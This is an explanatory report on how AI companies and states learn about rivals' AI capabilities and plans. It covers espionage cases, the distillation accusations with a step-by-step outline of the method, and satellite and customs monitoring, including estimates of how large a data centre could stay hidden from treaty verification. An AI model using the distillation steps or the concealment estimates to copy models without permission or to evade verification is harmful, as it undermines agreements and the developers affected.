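# Intelligence on Rivals' Intentions and Transparency Between Competitors in AI

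## What can be known about a rival AI programme, and why does it matter?

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI) try to learn what their competitors are building and how they plan to use it. They read papers and job advertisements, talk to competitors' former employees, study satellite images and sometimes spy. What they learn, or wrongly believe, affects how they behave. A developer that thinks a rival is about to overtake it may speed up, or spend less time on safety testing. A government in the same position may consider sabotage or even an attack on the rival's data centres. Reassuring evidence about the rival can give either of them a reason to wait.

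### Two rivalries

One rivalry is commercial. It runs between the frontier developers, or labs: the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the American ones, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba compete with them from China. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND, disagree about how dangerous such competition is. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.)

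Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is more pessimistic. As evidence, he cites the time outside testers get with a new model before release, which by 2025 was typically a few days to a few weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. He grants that safety testing had become quicker as it matured, but thinks competition explains part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Under such a policy, a company's beliefs about its competitors, right or wrong, directly affect its safety decisions.

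The other rivalry is between states, chiefly the United States and China. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and in September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", as reported in The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a top Chinese official also described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, and researchers at Chinese labs said they still trailed the American ones by months or more.

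Both sides fear coming second more than competitors in most industries do, because some people expect a small lead in AI to grow. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation may help to build the next one faster. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the worry that this feedback loop could quickly bring one country to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and give it a decisive advantage over everyone else. It is uncertain whether this would happen, but the prospect is enough to make coming second look intolerable.

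*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recounts a precedent, the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. One advocate replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second, and better information about Soviet laboratories would not by itself have settled that.

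### Capability and intention

A rival that buys several hundred thousand advanced AI chips might be planning to train a much larger model in secret, rent computing time to outside customers through a public cloud service, or resell the chips. An observer who knows the exact number of chips has learned something about what the rival is able to do (its capability), but much less about what it plans or has decided to do (its intention).

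*What Should We Expect of Intelligence?* (Treverton, 2011) draws a related distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Treverton once ran the process that produces America's National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' joint assessments for policymakers. A puzzle has an answer, even if the analyst doesn't know it, such as the number of warheads the Soviet SS-18 missile carried. A mystery has no answer yet, because the outcome depends on things that haven't happened. No spy could have stolen the date of the Soviet Union's collapse, for example, because it was a mystery. A puzzle can be as hard as a mystery. American agencies needed about a decade to find Osama bin Laden, and people involved in the decision to raid his compound put the odds that he was there at no better than six in ten.

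The number of chips is a puzzle. Their purpose may be a puzzle too, if the buyer has a settled plan. But the buyer may have ordered early because chips were scarce, and left the split between training and cloud customers for later. In that case there is no plan to discover, and the purpose is a mystery. Even a settled plan can change overnight, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a model the next, with no new delivery or building for a satellite to photograph. The decision to switch leaves few physical traces, such as a conversation, a message or a changed schedule on a server. Treverton writes in *Intelligence for an Age of Terror* that mysteries "are typically about people, not things".

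Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that outsiders can infer little about a state's intentions, because neither its domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide. Rosato explains why in a shorter policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans that matter, and they can lie about them. Character is a poor guide because historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination. Past behaviour helps only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances. Even if an outsider learned a state's present intentions with confidence, new leaders or new technology could change them.

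Rosato concludes that intense competition between the United States and China is virtually inevitable if China's rise continues. His argument does not support so strong a claim, because evidence too weak to make a state confident about a rival's intentions can still change its estimate of them. *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) is a reply to his article. Much of the literature on the subject distinguishes statements from actions that use up resources or limit later choices. Such actions are better evidence of intentions, because a government with hostile plans can issue the same soothing statement as one with peaceful plans. A rival learns little from the chip buyer's press release about its new cloud service. But if the buyer signs long contracts that commit most of the chips to outside customers, with heavy penalties for withdrawal, the secret training push becomes a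 less likely explanation.

Observers do not always weigh signals in this way. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, compared British assessments of Nazi Germany with American assessments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Political leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid impressions from personal meetings, while intelligence organisations relied on counts of weapons, which they had spent years learning to make. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish who was right. Still, the pattern suggests that an agency whose best data are chip shipments will be inclined to infer a rival's plans from them.

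Observers can also disbelieve a plan that a rival has announced. In 1987 William Odom, then director of the National Security Agency, correctly judged that Mikhail Gorbachev's programme would bring down the Soviet system if he followed it through. But Treverton recalls that Odom and others concluded Gorbachev could not intend to do what he said, because he did not seem to want that outcome.

Even a rival's capability is harder to measure in AI than it was with missiles. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting" and that existing measures of what models can do are imprecise. Much of the progress is in data and private code. Chips are among the few parts that an outsider can count, but tracing them can mislead. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send restricted Nvidia chips to China; he has pleaded not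 guilty. A White House official accused Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government has disputed the allegation, according to The Straits Times. Chips located in one country may therefore be used by another, and resale is a plausible explanation for a large order.

The biggest disagreement about intentions concerns China's programme as a whole. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in such a race. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no public Chinese statements or conduct that suggest a dash for superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines, partly because of Beijing's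 policy priorities. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies promoted the story of a race, some out of conviction and some while seeking contracts or lighter regulation. These accounts give good reason to distrust confident statements about Chinese aims, but they don't rule out a secret plan, since a well-kept one would leave much the same public record. The hypothetical chip order would alarm an official who already believes in the race, while a sceptic would probably assume the chips were for cloud computing.

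### Knowing about a rival and having what it has

A competitor might want several quite different things from a frontier developer. Some are facts about the rival. Others are the rival's technology itself.

| Item | What it consists of | Knowledge or technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The chips and computing time used to train and run models | Knowledge, mainly of capability |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model | Technology |
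| Algorithmic secrets | Unpublished methods that make training or running models better or cheaper | Technology, although the bare fact that a method exists is knowledge |
| Release dates | When the next model will reach customers | Knowledge of intention |
| Internal use of unreleased models | What the developer already does with models that nobody outside has seen | Knowledge, mainly of capability |
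| Safety decisions | Which tests the developer runs, and which results would delay a release | Knowledge, mainly of intention |
| Willingness to slow down | Whether the developer would hold back, and on what conditions | Knowledge of intention, often not yet settled |

The difference matters because technology changes what a competitor can do, not only what it believes. Learning a rival's release date does not make a company better at building models, but copying the rival's weights lets it catch up with that model immediately, provided it has the chips to run it. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, judges that frontier companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work, and that computing power would then be the main limit on what the thieves could do with it. Another possible explanation for the large chip order, then, is that the buyer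 wants to run a model it did not train.

One act of spying can yield both a rival's technology and information about its plans. An intruder who reaches a lab's internal network to copy weights may also find release schedules and test results there. Even with the weights alone, the thief can run the model and find out what the rival has achieved. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities, mainly yields technology. It doesn't require copying weights, and it reveals little about plans. The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale"; The Straits Times reports that China's government calls the accusations unfounded.

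A lab that discovers an intruder in its systems may not be able to tell whether the intruder wanted reassurance about the lab's plans or a copy of its best model, so it will probably prepare for the worse case.

### The security dilemma

That reaction is an example of what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often make other states less safe. Jervis illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened other countries whatever the British intended. The dilemma can arise even when no state is aggressive, because states can see each other's ships but not each other's intentions.

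A Chinese buyer might stockpile chips because it expects Washington to tighten export controls. If American officials see the stockpile and suspect a secret training push, they may tighten the controls, which would confirm the buyer's fear. The two governments also view the controls differently. Washington justifies them on national security grounds. In July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke against placing one country's security above that of others, which Mint read as a veiled criticism of the American chip bans.

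A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how this reasoning can overlook mutual restraint. W. G. Nicholson was considering whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if Britain and Russia both built railways there, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but that if Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favoured building, without listing the case in which neither side built.

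The dilemma is less severe for states that could survive a surprise, because they can wait and see. It is also less severe when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, sets a stricter condition: states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only where the two kinds of preparation differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

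Military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, contrast AI with rockets. By the 1970s the superpowers kept their long-range missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space launchers stood above ground and ran on liquid fuel, so observers could tell a weapon from a space programme. They cannot tell what a data centre is for by looking at its chips, because civilian and military AI can run on the same hardware and even use the same model.

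Companies face a milder form of the security dilemma. A lab that hurries a release to protect its position gives its competitors reason to hurry theirs. But Jervis assumes that states have no authority above them, while companies in one country are subject to courts and regulators that could bind them all at once.

### Transparency, monitoring and verification

Rivals who want to escape this trap can try to tell each other more. Three terms recur in discussions of how. Transparency is a developer's or a state's own disclosure of what it is doing, such as the chip buyer's announcement that its new data centre will serve cloud customers. Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about a rival's activity, with or without the rival's consent, such as tracking the site's construction and power use from outside. Verification is a check by someone else that a disclosure is true or a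 promise has been kept. For example, an inspector could compare the buyer's announcement with records of what the chips did.

Sarah Kreps, whose paper opens the debate in Kreps and colleagues, proposes moderate transparency: published test results, disclosures about models and some indication of computing use, but no inspections or public release of the models. She thinks uncertainty about rivals causes more miscalculation than their actual strength does, so fast, visible progress could be safer than slow, hidden progress. Brundage regards the speed itself as dangerous. Formal models of races are relevant to this dispute because they can treat information and speed separately. Kreps concedes that if one state discloses and the other conceals, the open one may be at a disadvantage.

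Verification faces a different obstacle, because inspections could expose secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the host country's other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors of an AI system, by contrast, would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, which a rival's spies would like to have. Researchers are studying whether technical methods can limit what an inspector sees.

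Verification also deals with past and present conduct. An inspector might establish how many chips the buyer holds and whether last month's work matched the declaration, but cannot know what the buyer will decide next year. A promise to hold back therefore needs checking for as long as it is meant to last.

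## How do AI companies find out what their competitors are planning?

AI companies try to find out what their competitors are planning by reading what they publish, testing their products, hiring their former employees and following the press. Companies can do all of this lawfully, but American prosecutors have brought cases against people who they say went further, by copying files or hiding a recorder in a meeting room.

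### Public records and products

A developer who wants to know whether a competitor will soon launch an AI agent for accountants is unlikely to find out from research papers. Papers describe work finished months earlier, and frontier companies keep their most valuable methods out of them. Patents are even slower, since the US patent office normally publishes an application eighteen months after filing, and many patented ideas never become products.

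Job advertisements are more useful, because hiring costs money. If the competitor advertises for a dozen former auditors and a salesperson to work with accounting firms, it has probably decided to enter that market. But the advertisements won't give the launch date, and the company can drop the project after filling the posts.

Suppliers and investors often learn of plans before the public does. A firm that makes cooling equipment for data centres knows how much a customer has ordered and when they want it. Investors see revenue forecasts and spending plans, and some invest in several rivals, as Microsoft and Nvidia have in OpenAI and Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements normally bar suppliers and investors from passing on such details, and competition law may too. Rivals can usually lawfully learn only vaguer information from them, such as that a factory has no spare capacity until spring.

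Companies must sometimes disclose their own plans. OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to sell shares to the public, and Mint reports that each will probably seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion. US securities law requires a company that does this to publish a prospectus describing its business, its main risks and how it plans to use the money. Lawsuits can also reveal plans. OpenAI told a court in October 2026, while defending itself against Apple, that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. False statements in a prospectus or court filing can bring penalties, so rivals have more reason to believe these documents than a press release. But lawyers word them carefully and seldom give a date unless they have to.

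A rival's released model is the easiest thing to study. A company can open an account, run its own tests and record the model's accuracy, speed and price. Repeating the tests with each release shows where the rival is improving fastest. If three successive models have become much better at spreadsheets, an accounting agent looks more likely. People also search new versions of a rival's app for the names of unfinished features, which can reveal a launch a few weeks ahead. These methods don't cover models that the rival uses only internally, which may matter most to a company afraid of falling behind.

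### Distillation

A developer with access to a rival's model can also copy some of its abilities by distillation. The process runs roughly like this:

1. The developer picks an ability that it wants, such as fixing bugs in software, and collects many thousands of tasks that call for it.
2. It sends the tasks to the rival's model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers, along with any working that the teacher shows.
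3. It throws out the bad answers. For bug fixes it can do this automatically, by running the repaired programs.
4. It trains its own model, the student, on the remaining answers. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer.
5. It tests the student, finds the weak spots and collects more tasks of that kind.

A developer that holds the teacher model's weights can see the probability the model assigned to every possible next word, which is much more informative than the one word it produced. An outside customer usually gets only the text and so needs more examples.

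Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a congressional committee. The US government has also made distillation accusations, which China's government has rejected as unfounded.

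Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures, because only Anthropic can see the account records behind them. They also cannot tell from the number of exchanges how much of a student model's ability came from the teacher, since that depends on which tasks the developer chose and on the rest of the model's training.

Distilling a rival's model, which means training another model on its outputs, can transfer problem-solving abilities but does not reveal the rival's plans, even when it works very well. The rival model's answers to coding tasks, for example, contain nothing about its developer's next release, future prices or safety decisions. Asking the model directly would not help much either, because its developer has no reason to put confidential plans in the training data and the model may make up a plausible answer.

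A company whose model is being copied may learn more about the copier's plans than the copier learns about the company's. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's copying campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax's requests focused on coding and using software tools, so Anthropic could guess what MiniMax wanted that model to be good at. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours.

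### Hiring a rival's staff

Employees change jobs often, and they know things that no product test can uncover, such as which projects their company has cancelled and why. More than 400 former Apple employees, including the head of its smart-glasses work, had joined OpenAI by the summer of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘LOL, I found out I can access the network storage’*. An engineer who moves knows her old employer's plans as they stood when she left. That knowledge goes out of date, perhaps within months, and the old employer can change its plans in response to her leaving.

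US law lets employees take their general skills to a new job, but not their employer's trade secrets. Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?* explains that to win a claim, a company must identify the secret, show that it took reasonable steps to protect it and prove that the information had economic value because it was not publicly known. The federal definition of a trade secret covers business plans as well as technical designs, so an unpublished release schedule can qualify.

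The law forbids acquiring such information by theft, bribery or deception, or by inducing someone to break a duty of confidence. It also forbids using a secret that you know someone else obtained that way. It allows working the secret out independently, or by reverse engineering (studying a product to learn how it works). A developer whose model a competitor has distilled may therefore find it easier to sue for breach of its terms of service than for theft of a trade secret.

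Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for each count, according to Associated Press' *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024). Economic espionage is a separate offence with a maximum sentence of fifteen years. To prove it, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one, so selling secrets to a private company abroad is not enough by itself.

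The hardest cases involve what employees remember. An engineer might spend six months at one lab on a training method that fails, then advise against it when colleagues at her next lab propose it. She has copied no files and probably considers the advice ordinary experience, but her former employer, which paid for the six months, may consider it a secret. Using a real trade secret from memory is no more lawful than using a copied one, but it is much harder for the former employer to prove. Federal law also prevents judges from keeping someone out of a job because of what she knows, and California, where many American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

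Elon Musk's company xAI ran into these limits when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It accused OpenAI of poaching engineers to obtain source code and other confidential information about its Grok chatbot, and claimed that one of them, Xuechen Li, had disclosed secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and permanently dismissed a revised version in June. According to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*, she found that asking a candidate about past work is not the same as inducing him to reveal secrets. She also found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that its former employees used stolen information at OpenAI. Because she ruled only on what xAI had alleged, the dismissal doesn't establish that no secrets reached OpenAI. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

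Apple made much more specific allegations when it sued OpenAI in July 2026. It said that an engineer, Chang Liu, kept access to Apple's internal file servers through a software bug and downloaded hardware designs and testing procedures after he started at OpenAI. It also said that interviewers asked some candidates to bring components, prototypes or design files. Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, allegedly used Apple's internal project names when questioning applicants. Apple also alleged that a supplier used a metal-finishing process Apple had developed, believing that Apple had authorised the work for OpenAI.

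OpenAI denies the allegations and argues that Apple wants to stop its own employees from leaving. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly, calling Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken". At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues and agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce that promise, but he has not decided whether OpenAI took or used Apple's secrets.

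OpenAI responded with its own accusation. It told the court that an employee who had come from Apple and later went back sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that its policies forbid using a former employer's confidential information. If OpenAI's account is right, Apple's leaders learned more about OpenAI's plans than they could have by testing its products.

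### Leaks to the press

A company can also read about its rival's plans in the news. Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI's first consumer device will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300. In its own court filing, OpenAI revealed only that it was planning a family of devices. According to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, The Information reported in the same month that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security company.

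Leaks like these can be far more specific about plans than a job advertisement, but readers seldom know who the source was or why they leaked the information. An employee who opposes a project may leak it to stop it, and a company may leak its own plan to impress investors or worry a competitor. Even a true report can mislead, because the plan it describes may not go ahead. The Information warned that the talks with Trail of Bits could fall apart. If they did, a competitor that had rushed to buy a security company in response would have reacted to a deal that never happened.

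Companies try to limit such leaks by controlling what their staff share. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers published a letter about their dismissal.

### Theft by insiders

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer yielded technology but little about the company's plans. Prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files while secretly working with two companies based in China. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that a Chinese AI start-up had offered him the post of chief technology officer. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. A later indictment, announced in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation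 To Alleged Plan*, raised this to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

Ding took thousands of pages, mostly about the chips and software in the supercomputers on which Google trains its models. A competitor could use them to build better data centres and to guess where Google was investing, but not to find out when Google meant to release its next model. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that thieves can use stolen AI code quickly, whereas someone who steals a chip design still has to manufacture the chip.

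### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

A hidden microphone could pick up plans that nobody has written down. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff in San Francisco found an audio recorder behind the television in a conference room used by executives. It was concealed in toilet paper and drew power from one of the television's USB ports, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

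According to the criminal complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people who met in the room often discussed OpenAI's unpublished research, product plans, strategic decisions and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to attend those meetings.

According to the complaint, security cameras recorded him near the room about half a dozen times in September. The room itself had no camera until OpenAI installed one after finding the recorder. The complaint says this camera filmed him on 5 October entering and apparently looking behind the television, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag. ANI's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI* reports that Alfozan allegedly used a workplace AI tool to ask about meeting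 rooms, calendars and the whereabouts of senior executives. Investigators also say that a chatbot account linked to his wife, which shared identifiers with his own, was used to ask how to build, conceal and remotely operate a recorder.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* points out that the indictment of 27 October did not add charges of trade-secret theft or economic espionage. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers call the allegations "wholly out of character" and say that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone.

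In November, prosecutors said they had also found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Some had AI-generated transcripts, and he had apparently sorted the files by date and renamed them by subject. His phone held a photograph of what looked like confidential terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. If OpenAI is right that the recorder behind the television had been there for only two days, the earlier recordings must have come from somewhere else.

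Nobody has shown that a government was behind any of this. At a hearing in October, prosecutors pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. According to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they suggested he might have wanted to improve his business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also said he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers answered that he was about to start parental leave, often travelled to Saudi Arabia and had an interview for US citizenship in November. The contact is weak evidence of spying, because a country trying to build an AI industry would be expected to recruit engineers.

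By mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but the defence plans to ask for a delay.

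OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, he mainly collected recordings of discussions about what the company could do and what it was considering. These could be very valuable to a competitor but easy to misread, because executives float ideas they later reject, and someone who hears one meeting may mistake a suggestion for a decision.

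### Warnings to staff

OpenAI was warning its employees about spies before it found the recorder. People familiar with its training sessions described one scenario to reporters, in which a stranger befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground. The stranger keeps turning up with a child and, between small talk, asks about the employee's work. Company leaders have also warned that outsiders might offer money, listen in cafes or try to seduce staff. Mint reports that Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

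The training includes a story about an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign spy service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne. When he turned her away, it sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. OpenAI also advises staff not to wear the company logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after meetings in case someone has recruited the cleaners.

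It is hard to say how common such approaches are. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments and so benefits from the worry, told reporters that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there", but he gave no data. OpenAI has warned about both competitors and state-backed spies, and an employee approached at a playground would have little chance of telling whether the stranger worked for a competitor or a state.

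This training is aimed at outsiders and does less to guard against colleagues who already have access. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insider threats, told Mint that companies usually check who people are when they hire them and then trust what they do. That approach misses employees whose loyalties or circumstances change later. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advised AI developers in Axios to begin by listing their confidential data and who can access it. Such a list might have helped protect the files that Ding copied, but it would not have covered a conversation in a conference room.

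## How do states watch each other's AI programmes?

Governments can follow a rival's AI developers in all the ways companies can. They can also photograph data centres from orbit, trace chips through customs records, intercept messages and recruit agents. Satellites and customs records mostly show what the rival has built. Learning what it plans usually requires intercepted messages, stolen documents or a human source.

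### Satellite images

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a large AI data centre needs rows of outdoor cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group uses such pictures to estimate a site's size. Images from the Sentinel-2 satellites, which are free and frequent but not very sharp, show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper images let analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. The group uses the details of this equipment to calculate how much power the chips inside could use. The cooling estimates can be off by a factor of two, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

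Heat also shows whether a site is running. SatVu, a company that takes thermal images from satellites, told DataCentreNews UK that its images can capture activity by day or night at a resolution of 3.5 metres. A finished building that stays cold may still be waiting for chips or a power connection.

No image shows what the chips are computing, or for whom. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from large cloud companies, so even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses the chips inside.

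### How large a data centre could stay hidden?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a data centre whose owner makes no effort to hide it probably becomes hard to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) The estimate is based on the size at which a site's cooling equipment stops looking unusual.

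| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd, because the building is so small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre container |

A site with 10,000 of these chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, but cooling towers normally serve much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

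The estimate also rests on a test of a computer program for detecting data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But recognising a data centre in an image is easier than finding one in a large country. Epoch AI, which starts its searches from news, rumours and existing databases, says it may overlook many sites below 100 MW, according to 404 Media.

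A spy agency that obtained electricity records could use them to narrow the search. By one estimate, only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide can draw more than 10 MW. But 10,000 to 30,000 can draw more than 0.1 MW, and so can many ordinary businesses.

An owner who tries to hide a site can probably conceal a larger one than an owner who doesn't. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they can't rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. They use chip production to set a rough upper limit. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A hidden site could be that large only if one owner had put nearly all of those chips in one place.

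Power use would not necessarily reveal such a site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might be able to generate the power secretly. It could also draw the power from the grid. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30,000 MW with 2.5% of China's average generating capacity, so 130 MW would be about 0.01%. That is too little to stand out in national figures, although the site would still need a substation and power lines.

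Hiding a data centre under the sea would solve the cooling problem but make repairs very difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 16,384 chips. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, and many common repairs require someone to unplug a part or clean a cable. Heat sensors probably wouldn't find the site once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Observers would have a better chance during construction, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and their transponders broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, would be more practical.

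A developer could also split training across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that searches for hidden data centres become less useful as developers get better at this.

These sizes are small by the standards of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by around 2027. A hidden site with 100,000 would have 4% of that. A state would be unlikely to win a race through scale alone with such a site, but could use it to run a stolen model or test new training methods.

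A secret programme could be larger than any one site. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. That would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips unaccounted for. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* cites a much higher median estimate for a secret project, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers it. Both estimates are for a scenario where the two governments have made a deal and let in auditors, so one country searching alone would probably miss more.

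### Chips and customs records

Customs records can show where chips and other data-centre equipment go, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) lists them among the ways to find undeclared sites. They are less useful when smugglers falsify the paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there.

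The range is wide because Epoch AI had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and news investigations described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 80%, which would put the true total about a quarter above that figure, down to 10%, which would make it ten times as high. As a check, it estimated how many dealers in China were selling banned chips and how many chips each sold, which gave a similar but slightly higher answer.

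Inspections don't always catch smuggling. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites an investigation by The Information into servers that smugglers had already sent to China. When the smugglers heard that an inspector was coming, they copied the servers' serial numbers and attached the copies to other machines.

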